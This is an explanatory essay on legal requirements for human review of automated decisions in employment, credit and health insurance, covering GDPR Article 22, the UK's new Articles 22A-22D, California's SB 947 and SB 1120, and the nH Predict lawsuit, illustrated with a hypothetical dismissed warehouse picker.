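Uber said that its software only flagged suspicious behaviour, that a specialist team in Kraków then investigated, and that two employees had to agree before closing an account. A lower court accepted this explanation in 2021. The appeal court rejected it because Uber hadn't shown that its staff's involvement was much more than symbolic. The court noted that Uber hadn't explained what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had, and that the reviewers hadn't spoken to the drivers.

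Uber did not meet the legal requirement for human involvement by having two reviewers, so the warehouse is unlikely to meet it with a manager and a personnel officer who looked at the same screen.

However, the court ruled on what Uber could prove, which might differ from what its staff did. The team in Kraków may have investigated each driver thoroughly, and Uber may have documented it badly. Another company's records might show that a manager had every file open for five minutes, even though he didn't read them. Putting the burden of proof on the company still makes sense, because a driver in Birmingham can't find out what somebody in Kraków looked at. The ruling doesn't bind courts in other EU countries.

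### The UK's lighter rules

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026, slightly later than the January date Adams-Prassl had given for the end of the general right to a human decision.

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This puts into legislation an idea that the EU has developed through guidelines and court rulings. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision depended on *profiling*, the automatic evaluation of characteristics such as a person's work performance. The decision in Marta's case depended almost entirely on profiling.

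But if Marta's dismissal was solely automated, UK data protection law requires much less of her employer than EU law does. The EU prohibits such decisions unless an exception applies, whereas the UK generally allows them with safeguards. The organisation must inform the person, let them make representations, and let them obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Under that law, a warehouse in Leeds could have software dismiss Marta without a manager's involvement, as long as it provided these safeguards, including human intervention afterwards if she sought it. She might still have a claim for unfair dismissal under employment law.

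The UK still restricts solely automated decisions that use sensitive data. An organisation can make one only if the person explicitly consents, or if there is a substantial public interest and a contract or law requires or permits the decision. Items picked per hour aren't sensitive data, but the stricter rule would apply if the software also used Marta's medical records to predict how fast she should work.

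Under Article 22C, Marta can demand human intervention only if no human was meaningfully involved in the decision. An employer that openly lets software dismiss people must therefore offer her human intervention, but an employer owes her nothing under that article if it persuades a court that a manager's thirty seconds of attention was meaningful. This gives employers a reason to keep the manager in the process even if he never presses "refuse". The EU's rules have the same effect.

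The Act uses a weaker test for the intelligence services. A decision is "entirely automated" only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to "accept, reject or influence" it. Marta's manager had that opportunity for every name, so her dismissal would not count as entirely automated under this test. It probably would under Article 22A, because he didn't use the opportunity.

The Act sometimes lets the police involve a person only after a decision has been made. A force can skip the usual safeguards if, for example, telling a suspect about the decision might ruin an investigation. It must then reconsider the decision as soon as it reasonably can, with meaningful human involvement.

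The Act doesn't define "meaningful". A minister can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations declaring that certain cases do or don't count as meaningful human involvement. The regulations could require that reviewers see the original data, or declare that a click is enough. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, already advises in its guidance on AI that reviewers should weigh up the system's recommendation, consider other factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. In March 2026 it published draft guidance on the new articles. The draft can change, and even final guidance wouldn't bind a court.

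Any such guidance is hard to apply to recruitment, which the regulator has examined separately. If software rejects 4,800 of 5,000 applicants and a recruiter carefully reads the other 200 applications, the process is "human-led" only for those 200 applicants.

### When an employer "primarily relies" on software

California's SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, addresses cases like Marta's. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. It covers systems that turn data into a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation, and that help or replace human judgement (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026). It excludes calculators and databases. The warehouse's software does more than a calculator because it prints "dismiss" next to a person's name, although the warehouse might argue that it only divides items by hours.

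Under SB 947, an employer may not rely "solely" on a system to discipline or dismiss anyone. An employer that "primarily relies" on a system's output must direct a human to corroborate the decision. If the output can't be corroborated, or the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it to make the decision.

The second rule avoids a weakness in the European approach. In Rotterdam, Article 22 doesn't apply if the manager's click counts as real involvement. In Fresno, the employer might persuade a court that the click meant it hadn't relied *solely* on the software. But it would still have relied on it *primarily*, since the manager saw nothing else, so someone would have to corroborate Marta's score.

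What counts as corroboration is less clear. The law lets the reviewer use either "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS (automated decision system) output" or other relevant information, such as personnel files or witness interviews. The personnel officer compared Marta's score with three weeks of scanner records, and they matched. Her employer could call this corroboration, even though the score came from those records and the scanner was faulty. Marta's lawyer could reply that corroboration normally means finding separate support, and that comparing a number with its own source doesn't provide it.

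An earlier version would have helped Marta more. It required a human reviewer to "conduct an independent investigation" and collect supporting information, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. A reviewer who did that might have asked her supervisor, who could have mentioned the scanner. The word "corroborate" may also mislead reviewers, because corroborating a decision means looking for support for it. A manager who wants to justify a dismissal can usually find a mediocre appraisal in the file.

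The law also doesn't say when reliance becomes "primary". According to an article in the National Law Review, litigation will probably test this. The weight an employer gives the software's score can understate how much the decision depends on it. Suppose an employer decides whom to dismiss by rating workers on attendance, accuracy, a supervisor's opinion and a software score, each worth 25 points. Nearly everyone gets 20 points on each of the first three, while software scores range from 5 to 25. The software score is worth a quarter of the total, but it determines almost every dismissal. A better test might be how often the outcome would have changed if the employer had ignored the software.

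Marta wouldn't have to prove any of this from outside the company. Once someone shows that the employer used a system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules on human review and notice. But the clause that shifts the burden starts with "a disciplinary or deactivation decision" and mentions termination only later, so an employer might argue that it doesn't cover dismissals. "Deactivation" seems to be left over from an earlier version.

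The fixed penalty is $500 per violation. If each dismissal counted as one violation, approving all forty names without corroboration would cost the warehouse $20,000. If a proper review took an hour and cost $50 per name, reviewing the whole list would cost $2,000. An employer that considered only these two totals would expect to save money by breaking the law if it thought the chance of a penalty was below one in ten. The state's Labor Commissioner can investigate but doesn't have to. A lawsuit could cost the employer much more, because the law also allows public prosecutors to sue and mentions punitive damages and legal fees.

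### What California narrowed

SB 947 is a narrower version of SB 7, which Newsom vetoed on 13 October 2025 (Fisher Phillips, *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace*). SB 7 would have covered nearly all employment decisions, including hiring, promotion and the assignment of work, according to another National Law Review article. It would also have protected independent contractors, and in most cases it would have required employers to tell people about a system before using it, whereas SB 947 requires notice only afterwards. In his veto message, Newsom complained that SB 7 would impose unfocused notice requirements even on businesses using harmless tools.

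Legislators narrowed SB 947 further during 2026. Successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that early versions let workers sue for damages themselves, which the final law doesn't. The early versions also gave workers a copy of their data from the last twelve months, but the final law gives them only a description. The final version replaced "worker" with "employee" in most places and removed most references to deactivation, the term app companies use for closing a driver's account.

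SB 947 protects employees, so it may not help people like the drivers in the Amsterdam case, since many app drivers in California are legally independent contractors. It also doesn't cover hiring, so it doesn't protect job applicants whom software rejects. An employer could use the same scoring system to reject 500 applicants without review and to recommend dismissing one employee, and the law would require it to corroborate only the dismissal.

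State senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, argues that human oversight is needed to prevent abuses as employers turn to AI to save money. His office's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026) said the bill would be the first law of its kind in the United States. Critics of such laws worry about cost and lawsuits, and the National Law Review's first article warns employers of "significant new process requirements and litigation exposure". The critics are right that the threshold is vague, since a careful employer can't tell in advance whether it "primarily relies" on a score. But the simplest way to stay within the law is to have someone check the score against other evidence before dismissing anyone, as the law intends.

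### Decisions about medical care

California takes a stricter approach to health insurance. Under SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, insurers' software may not deny, delay or change care based even partly on medical necessity. Only a doctor or another licensed professional who is competent in the medical issue may do so. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

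If an insurer refuses a patient physiotherapy as medically unnecessary, the law requires that a qualified person made that decision, whether the insurer relied "solely" or "primarily" on software or used it only a little. The law also sets out what the reviewer must consider, in more detail than Article 22 or SB 947. A similar rule for Marta's warehouse might say that only a manager who knows picking work can dismiss a picker, after reading the picker's file and hearing from her supervisor.

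SB 1120 still lets software approve care without a doctor. This makes sense if the main concern is patients going without treatment they need. But nobody has to check for the opposite mistake, such as approving surgery that a patient would be better off without, although her own doctor should have considered that.

A law that names the right professional doesn't guarantee that she pays attention. A doctor employed by the insurer could have the patient's history open and still approve a refusal in thirty seconds, as Marta's manager did. But the doctor would find it harder to claim that approving it so quickly was her job, because the law specifies what she should have considered.

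### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025, while California was adding requirements, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU rules on data and technology.

The Commission's text would have replaced the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a statement that companies may make such decisions only if one of the existing exceptions applies. It would also have changed the contract exception to let software make a decision that was necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

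The new wording might not have changed much, since the court in SCHUFA already treated Article 22 as a prohibition with exceptions. But courts tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly, and they might be less strict if the law began with what companies may do.

The change to the contract exception would matter more. Suppose an online bank receives 10,000 loan applications a day. It could hire enough people to assess them all, so on a strict reading it isn't *necessary* for software to decide. Supporters of the change can argue that this reading makes the exception almost useless, because a person could make nearly any decision about a contract. Critics can reply that without the strict reading, "necessary" may mean little more than "convenient", since a company could arrange its business around software and then say it needs the software.

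In Rotterdam today, Marta could argue that her employer didn't need to automate the decision because her manager could have read her file. Under the Commission's text, that argument would no longer be enough, but she could still argue that her employer didn't need to dismiss her in order to carry out her contract.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, has revised the proposal. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed an early Council draft that appeared to remove the changes to the structure of Article 22. But the contract change returned in a softer form. A Council note from April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a new draft that kept the prohibition and its character as a right. A *recital*, an explanatory paragraph at the start of an EU law, would make clear that a company can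 rely on the contract exception even if software isn't the only possible way to decide. A May draft (Council of the EU, 2026) repeated this, and neither the recital nor the amendment to Article 22 changed in June, according to the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026).

Some people who want looser rules dislike this way of legislating. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticises the Council for trimming the law, expanding the recitals and leaving more to regulators, whose strict readings, it argues, made reform necessary. The criticism is of the drafts in general, but a bank might well have the same complaint about Article 22. A recital helps courts interpret a law but is not binding, so a bank that relied on one to replace its loan officers would be taking a risk.

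The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The summary in Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* doesn't mention Article 22. The omission would fit with the modest amendment from June, but it doesn't confirm that the Council kept that wording. Other parts of the package did change after June. The presidency had dropped a separate provision on using personal data for AI, and The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports that it returned in October under a new number.

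The European Parliament has yet to adopt a position, and negotiations can't begin until it does. According to the privacy group noyb, as reported by The Paypers, most members of the centre-right European People's Party have tended to favour loosening EU digital rules in general, the centre-left has tried to keep the current rules, and far-right groups have increasingly opposed the proposals. This doesn't show how they would vote on Article 22. The current Article 22 remains in force until the Parliament and the Council agree on a text.

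### Triggers, duties and penalties

| Law | What triggers it | What a person must do | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, including a score on which others draw strongly | Take a real part in the decision unless an exception applies; under the contract and consent exceptions, intervene if the affected person asks | A fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; compensation for harm |
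| UK, Articles 22A to 22D: most data | A significant decision with no meaningful human involvement | Nothing beforehand; intervene if the affected person asks | A fine of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; compensation for harm |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D: sensitive data | The same kind of decision, based at least partly on sensitive data | Take a meaningful part beforehand, unless the consent or public interest condition applies | As for other data |
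| California, SB 947: "solely" | An employer relies only on a system to discipline or dismiss an employee | Take some part in the decision; the law doesn't say how much | $500 per violation; possible court orders, punitive damages and legal fees |
| California, SB 947: "primarily relies" | An employer relies mainly on a system's output to discipline or dismiss an employee | Corroborate the output; if this fails, the employer can't use it | As for "solely" |
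| California, SB 1120 | A health insurer denies, delays or changes care as medically unnecessary | A competent licensed professional considers the patient's circumstances and decides | Penalties from the regulator; a wilful breach by a health plan is a crime |

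## Notice, explanation and the right to contest a decision

Laws that let software make decisions usually rely on the affected person to catch mistakes afterwards. Marta did this when she appealed and named the cause of the error. She still lost, because the personnel officer only compared her score with the records it came from.

Many people never get a wrong decision reversed. To do so, a person must learn that a system was involved, get reasons she can answer, bring a challenge in time to a body that can hear it, and persuade somebody with the power to change the outcome. Even if someone dismissed because of a faulty scanner gets that decision reversed, others dismissed because of the same fault may stay dismissed unless somebody looks for them.

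### Finding out that a system was involved

Marta's letter mentioned careful consideration, so she might well have defended her attitude or attendance instead of asking for the scanner records. The GDPR requires companies to tell people about solely automated decisions, but an employer that believes its manager made the decision will think it has nothing to disclose.

Article 26(11) of the EU's AI Act requires deployers of certain high-risk AI systems to inform people when they use those systems to make, or assist in making, decisions about them. The duty would therefore still apply if a manager had to approve the decision. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, dismissal, credit scoring and public benefits.

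This duty doesn't apply yet. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* (2026) lists Article 26(11) among the provisions given fixed application dates by an amendment adopted in June 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk duties as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to the listed uses, including dismissal.

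Even in 2028, Marta might receive no notice, because the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules people wrote. Her employer's program may just divide items by hours and compare the result with 95. The Act would more easily cover the self-training version. An employer could therefore have to notify workers about a system that nobody can fully explain, but not about one simple enough to explain in a sentence.

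### Reasons that a person can answer

The EU Court of Justice considered what a company must explain about an automated decision in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment found that she couldn't afford it. She asked the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, how it had reached that result. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and refused to say more because its method was a trade secret. The information it gave her showed that she had very good credit, the opposite of what the operator had been told.

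The Court ruled that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. It derived this right from Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The Court reasoned that the main purpose of this information is to let people use their right to contest the decision, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it.

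A company can fail this test by disclosing too much as well as too little. The Court held that a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because few people could understand it. It suggested that a company might instead tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. The company must also explain what it actually did, so if Dun & Bradstreet's assessment differed from the one it described to CK, it has to explain the difference.

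For Marta, such an explanation might be that a score of 95 in any one of the three weeks would have kept her off the list. The GDPR would also entitle her to a copy of her scanner records, but those include only the items the scanner registered. The stock counts that could prove her right probably aren't her personal data, so she might have no right to see them.

An explanation of this kind can also point a person towards the wrong remedy. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) describes research on *actionable recourse*, a person's ability to reverse an unfavourable decision by changing things within her control. Marta's scanner missed one item in eight, so she would have had to pick 109 items an hour for the system to record 95. Advice to work faster would have been accurate, and following it would have saved her job, but she was already fast enough.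 Recourse would only have helped her satisfy a faulty system, when she needed to show that the decision was wrong.

The Court also limited the use of trade secrets as a reason to withhold information. A company that wants to keep something secret must show it to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. CK might still not see everything, but Dun & Bradstreet can't decide by itself what to withhold. Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would reveal a business secret, and the Court ruled that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket exclusion.

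All of this applies only to solely automated decisions. Article 86 of the AI Act, by contrast, entitles the affected person to an explanation when a deployer bases a seriously harmful decision on the output of a listed high-risk system, even if a human made the final decision. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, and it doesn't include a right to have the decision changed.

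It is unclear when people can start using this right. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the duties that the 2026 amendment postponed, so read literally, it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system appear to be among those postponed until December 2027. A worker who relied on Article 86 before then could expect her employer to argue that no system legally counts as high-risk yet.

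### Reaching a forum in time

CK won a final judgment against Dun & Bradstreet in October 2019. The city authority in Vienna then refused to enforce it, saying the company had already explained enough, although it had told her nothing new since the judgment. She went back to court, and the EU Court ruled in February 2025, but the national court still has to decide the case, according to the EU Court's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Few people would pursue a dispute over a €10 phone contract for more than five years, and anyone who needed a phone would have bought one elsewhere.

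Under the GDPR, a company normally has one month to respond to a request, and can take two more if the request is complex. A three-month wait may be tolerable for someone who wants to know why a shop refused her credit, but it is a long time for Marta to live without wages, and a patient who loses her place in a nursing home may have to leave within days.

### Being heard by someone who can reverse the decision

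Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives people separate rights to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision, so a company could honour one and neglect another. If Marta could type her story into a box that nobody reads, she would have expressed her point of view without obtaining human intervention. A manager who read it but had no power to reinstate her would provide human intervention, but no real chance to contest the decision.

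The intervention has to come from "the controller", the organisation responsible for using the data, so the organisation reviews its own decision. Article 22(3) doesn't require the reviewer to be independent of the person who made the first decision, doesn't specify what evidence the reviewer should look at, and doesn't suspend the decision during the review.

The EU's Digital Services Act has more detailed rules for complaints about online platforms. Suppose a marketplace's software closes a trader's account for selling counterfeit shoes, but the shoes are genuine. She has at least six months to complain, free of charge, and the platform must reverse its decision if her complaint shows the decision was wrong. Under Article 20(6), appropriately qualified staff must supervise how the platform decides complaints, and the platform can't rely on automation alone. Small platforms are generally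 exempt.

This lets software make millions of routine decisions while people handle the disputed ones, which is a reasonable use of their time. But "supervision" is vague enough to include one qualified employee overseeing software that drafts a thousand rejections a day. She would have less time for each trader than Marta's manager had for each picker.

Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) that the United States should adopt a right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process. They describe two main choices for lawmakers designing such a right. Lawmakers can write precise rules for how a challenge works or leave a general standard, and they can provide only a procedure or also say what makes a decision wrong. These choices produce four basic types, which can be used to compare existing schemes. Article 22(3) of the GDPR is a general standard that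 provides only a procedure. It lets people contest a decision but leaves the company to work out how, and it doesn't say when a challenge should succeed.

American credit card law, one of the schemes Kaminski and Urban examine, is much more precise. It lists what counts as a billing error. A customer has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing, and the card company must resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, up to a maximum of 90 days. Until then, it can't try to collect the disputed amount. The rules are specific enough that a customer can follow them without a lawyer and a card company would find it hard to pretend that it had complied.

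A similar law for warehouses might require an employer to check any disputed pick rate against stock counts within two weeks, and to cancel the dismissal if the two didn't match. That would have saved Marta's job. It wouldn't help a picker whose rate fell because her supervisor kept sending her to clean the loading bay, unless the law also covered that situation. A general standard could cover her, but she would have to persuade someone that it did, probably against an employer with a better lawyer. Legislators can use both approaches. Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a minister can make regulations about how and when a company must provide the safeguards. Those regulations could set deadlines, which the right currently lacks.

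### Correcting the same error for other people

Suppose Marta gets her job back, but the faulty scanner goes back on the shelf and another picker takes it on Monday. The warehouse may also have dismissed somebody who used it in the spring and never thought to blame it. The company could find these people in an afternoon by checking who had used the scanner, but Article 22(3) gives Marta rights over the decision about her and doesn't require anyone to look for the others.

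Under other parts of the GDPR, companies have to keep personal data accurate and take reasonable steps to correct mistakes, so a regulator could argue that an employer that knows about a broken scanner must correct everyone's records. But somebody has to tell the regulator about the scanner, and an employer may prevent that by quietly reinstating Marta and asking her to keep the settlement confidential.

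### The dispute over nH Predict

A lawsuit in Minnesota alleges failures at nearly every step. The patients' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) accuses UnitedHealth of using a tool called nH Predict to cut off *post-acute care*, such as nursing or rehabilitation after a hospital stay, that their doctors thought necessary. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run with public money as an alternative to Medicare, the US government's health insurance mainly for older people.

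According to the complaint, nH Predict compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients, then estimates how long she will need care. The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth set targets to keep nursing home stays within 1% of the forecast (less than five hours for a 20-day stay) and disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from the forecast. It also alleges that staff refused to show patients their nH Predict reports because the information was proprietary, and that the company restarted the process against patients who won an appeal.

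The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022 at age 91. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* reports that UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, covered about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died.

UnitedHealth denies the allegations. It says that medical directors make all coverage decisions and AI makes none, as quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. In UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, the company again denied that it punished staff for departing from the forecasts or kept the reports from patients. The dispute is therefore largely about what the doctors did with nH Predict's forecasts. If they approved whatever the tool suggested,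 both sides' descriptions would be partly true.

In the most important ruling so far, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the judge dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. He let two claims about the insurance contract continue because UnitedHealth had told customers in its own documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about their care. The patients' surviving case therefore depends on what the insurer wrote, not on any general right to a human decision, and an insurer could try to avoid a similar lawsuit by removing that statement from its documents.

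Patients normally have to finish Medicare's appeals process before they can sue, and none of these patients had. The judge excused them because two of their allegations, if true, would make the process pointless. UnitedHealth allegedly issued a new denial whenever a patient won, and paid the few claims that reached the last stage, so that nobody received the final decision needed to sue. As in the Workday case, the judge assumed the allegations were true and has not decided whether they are.

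In March 2026, the District Court's *Order* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgement, and what the company's internal AI Review Board did about it. UnitedHealth can withhold the tool's source code, data and rules. The patients' lawyers may learn what the company told its staff to do with a forecast, but they will find it harder to check whether the forecasts were accurate. The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute claims more than doubled after it began using nH Predict and naviHealth, the subsidiary that developed the tool. The increase is consistent with the allegations, although naviHealth may have made other changes at the same time.

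The court hasn't yet decided whether the case can go ahead as a class action, on behalf of everyone in the same position. Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask for this and expected the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. Those dates may slip, because on 1 September the US District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) extended one deadline and told the parties to propose changes to others. Three of the patients who were suing in their own names in April 2024 had died by September 2026, and their estates have replaced them.

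### What 200 appeals can reveal

According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appeal, and UnitedHealth or a judge reverses more than 90% of the denials they challenge. If an insurer denied 100,000 claims at those rates, there would be 200 appeals and more than 180 reversals. The other 99,800 denials would stand without anyone checking whether they were right, and those patients would go without care or pay for it themselves.

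The complaint describes this as a 90% error rate, but the 200 people who appeal may be very different from the rest. The total number of wrong denials depends almost entirely on the cases that nobody reviewed:

| Share of the 99,800 unchallenged denials that were wrong | Total wrong denials, including the 180 reversed | Share of wrong denials that appeals corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,178 | 15% |
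| 10% | 10,160 | 1.8% |
| 50% | 50,080 | 0.4% |
| 90% | 90,000 | 0.2% |

Only the last row matches the complaint's description. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which suggests a lower error rate among decisions that aren't appealed. But a patient who is too ill or confused to appeal might also have a strong case. Some reversals also happen because a doctor sends in a missing document, so the first decision may have been reasonable on the evidence available.

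Both of the complaint's figures are weak. The 0.2% comes from a study of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces in 2021, which are a different kind of insurance from Medicare Advantage. The patients plead the 90% "upon information and belief", meaning they think it is true but don't claim to know it first-hand. UnitedHealth denies the 90% figure and says it seems to describe Medicare Advantage insurers in general.

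HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that insurers across Medicare Advantage denied 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of these denials and won more than 80% of the appeals. That is roughly 384,000 appeals and at least 307,000 reversals, so appeals are far more common than the complaint suggests, but 2.8 million denials still went unchallenged. The newsletter also reports that federal investigators examined nursing home requests that naviHealth had processed and found that insurers reversed 97% of the denials that patients appealed. We can't infer from that rate how many of the unchallenged denials were wrong, but it is a very good reason to investigate them.

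### People who don't appeal

Huq's objection that richer families would appeal exam grades more often applies to appeal rights in general, because appealing takes time, money and often advice. Suppose a system wrongly refuses 1,000 richer people and 1,000 poorer people. If 20% of the richer group and 5% of the poorer group appeal, and nine in ten appeals succeed in each group, appeals overturn 180 refusals of richer people and 45 of poorer people. The final result is then unequal, even though the system wrongly refused the same number of people in each group.

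The cost of losing can also deter people from appealing. McKnight's Long-Term Care News reports that nursing home patients hesitate to appeal because they may have to pay for a longer stay if they lose. Robodebt similarly burdened people, who had to find old payslips to disprove a debt.

Abolishing appeals would restore equality by taking 45 successful appeals away from the poorer group, so the objection is to relying on appeals alone. One answer is to review some decisions that nobody has challenged. If the insurer in the example had independent doctors examine 400 of the 99,800 unchallenged denials, chosen at random, and they found 80 mistakes, the estimated error rate would be about 20%, give or take four percentage points, or roughly 16,000 to 24,000 wrong denials. The doctors would review only twice as many cases as the 200 that were appealed, and those appeals can't provide such an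 estimate however carefully somebody studies them.

The sample would directly help only 80 people, so the insurer would also have to reopen similar cases if the error rate passed some limit. British law already requires the police to reconsider automated decisions they made without the usual safeguards, even if nobody complains.

Collective complaints can help when many people have the same problem. A union might notice that three dismissed pickers had used the same scanner, which none of them could have known alone. The GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit organisation to complain for them, and member states may let such organisations act without anyone's authorisation. Collective action can be slow in court, though. Nearly three years after the Minnesota case began, it still formally covers only the named patients, and UnitedHealth maintains that a class action wouldn't be appropriate.

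Lawmakers can also require that a decision be suspended while someone reviews it. Marta would keep her wages during the review, and her employer would have a reason to finish it quickly. The Minnesota judge pointed out that his court had found no irreparable harm in an earlier case where benefits continued during the appeal, whereas the nursing home patients had to pay or leave. Suspension does encourage hopeless appeals, since even a rightly dismissed worker would gain a few weeks' pay by appealing. A fast review keeps that amount small. Suspension is also harder to use when the decision is a refusal, because a bank can't suspend its refusal of a loan without lending the money.

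For nursing home patients, it matters who pays for the extra days if the appeal fails. If the insurer can bill the patient, she faces the same risk McKnight's describes, and a cautious family may still take her home.

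## How to design human oversight that works

Appeals help only the people who bring them, so it would be better for the warehouse to catch its mistakes before anyone loses a job. Lawmakers often respond to this problem by requiring human oversight. But a badly designed requirement can make things worse by giving people a reason to trust a system that nobody is really checking.

### How oversight can protect a bad system

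In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, who also ran the bail and loan experiments with Chen, examined 41 laws, guidelines and manuals on how people should oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all 41 assume people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, and that most of the evidence suggests people can't do so reliably.

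He thinks this leads to a second flaw. An agency can defend using an unreliable tool by saying that a person checks every result. If the tool then harms someone, the agency can blame that person, who becomes a moral crumple zone.

Green's clearest example is from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers who used it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The investigation was poor, but the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible than the officers because they had chosen to use such a system.

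He also finds a contradiction in *State v. Loomis*. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores, but upheld Loomis's sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Showing a judge the score only makes sense if it can change a sentence, and in that case the court should have asked whether the score was good enough to do that.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *Humanwashing* about the phrase "human in the loop". They compare it to greenwashing, in which a company uses environmental language to make a product look better than it is. Engineers who design remote-controlled machines use "loop" literally, because information travels from the sensors to a controller and instructions travel back. A decision like Marta's dismissal has no such return path. In everyday speech, keeping a colleague "in the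 loop" means telling him what is going on, usually without expecting him to do anything. Marta's manager was in the loop in this everyday sense.

Wilson and colleagues suggest asking anyone who claims to have a human in the loop what effect that person has, and what evidence shows it. They cite a review of more than 100 studies, which found that people and AI together did worse on average than whichever was better alone. Performance fell where the AI was better than the people, and rose where it wasn't. Wilson and colleagues conclude that better models may lead to poorer outcomes, but this doesn't follow. Suppose an AI system is right 90% of the time alone and 87% with a human reviewer. If a new version is right 96% of the time alone and 92% with the reviewer, the reviewer now lowers accuracy by four points instead of three, but the decisions have still improved.

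### Making the institution justify the system first

Green would put the main burden on the institution that wants to use the system. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, a government agency would have to publish a written justification and get it approved by the public or a democratically accountable body.

The agency would first have to show that the algorithm belongs in the decision. Green would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, however accurate the tool is. For other uses, whether an algorithm belongs depends on how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm has passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness, and outsiders can inspect its code and data. The agency would need stronger evidence when a mistake could do more harm.

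| | The decision needs little discretion | The decision needs a lot of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm is trustworthy | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit |
| The algorithm isn't trustworthy | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |

If people are going to oversee the algorithm, the agency would also have to show that they can do it well enough. It would test their oversight in experiments, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would do the job, and would keep monitoring it afterwards. For the approval stage, Green suggests copying Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments that want surveillance technology must publish a report, discuss it at a public meeting and get the city council's permission.

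The first round of experiments might reject an arrangement that works. Hotline workers in Allegheny County caught wrong scores that members of the public might have missed without the calls and the county's records. It would be safer to use the first round to find design faults and to base the decision on how trained staff perform with their usual evidence.

Green's proposal covers governments, so it wouldn't apply to Marta's employer. But a warehouse could publish a similar justification and ask the workers' representatives to approve it. The pickers might well have told the director that the scanners were unreliable.

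### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the developer and the deployer. Under Article 14, the developer must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14* says the people who do this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
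- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

These requirements apply only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate".

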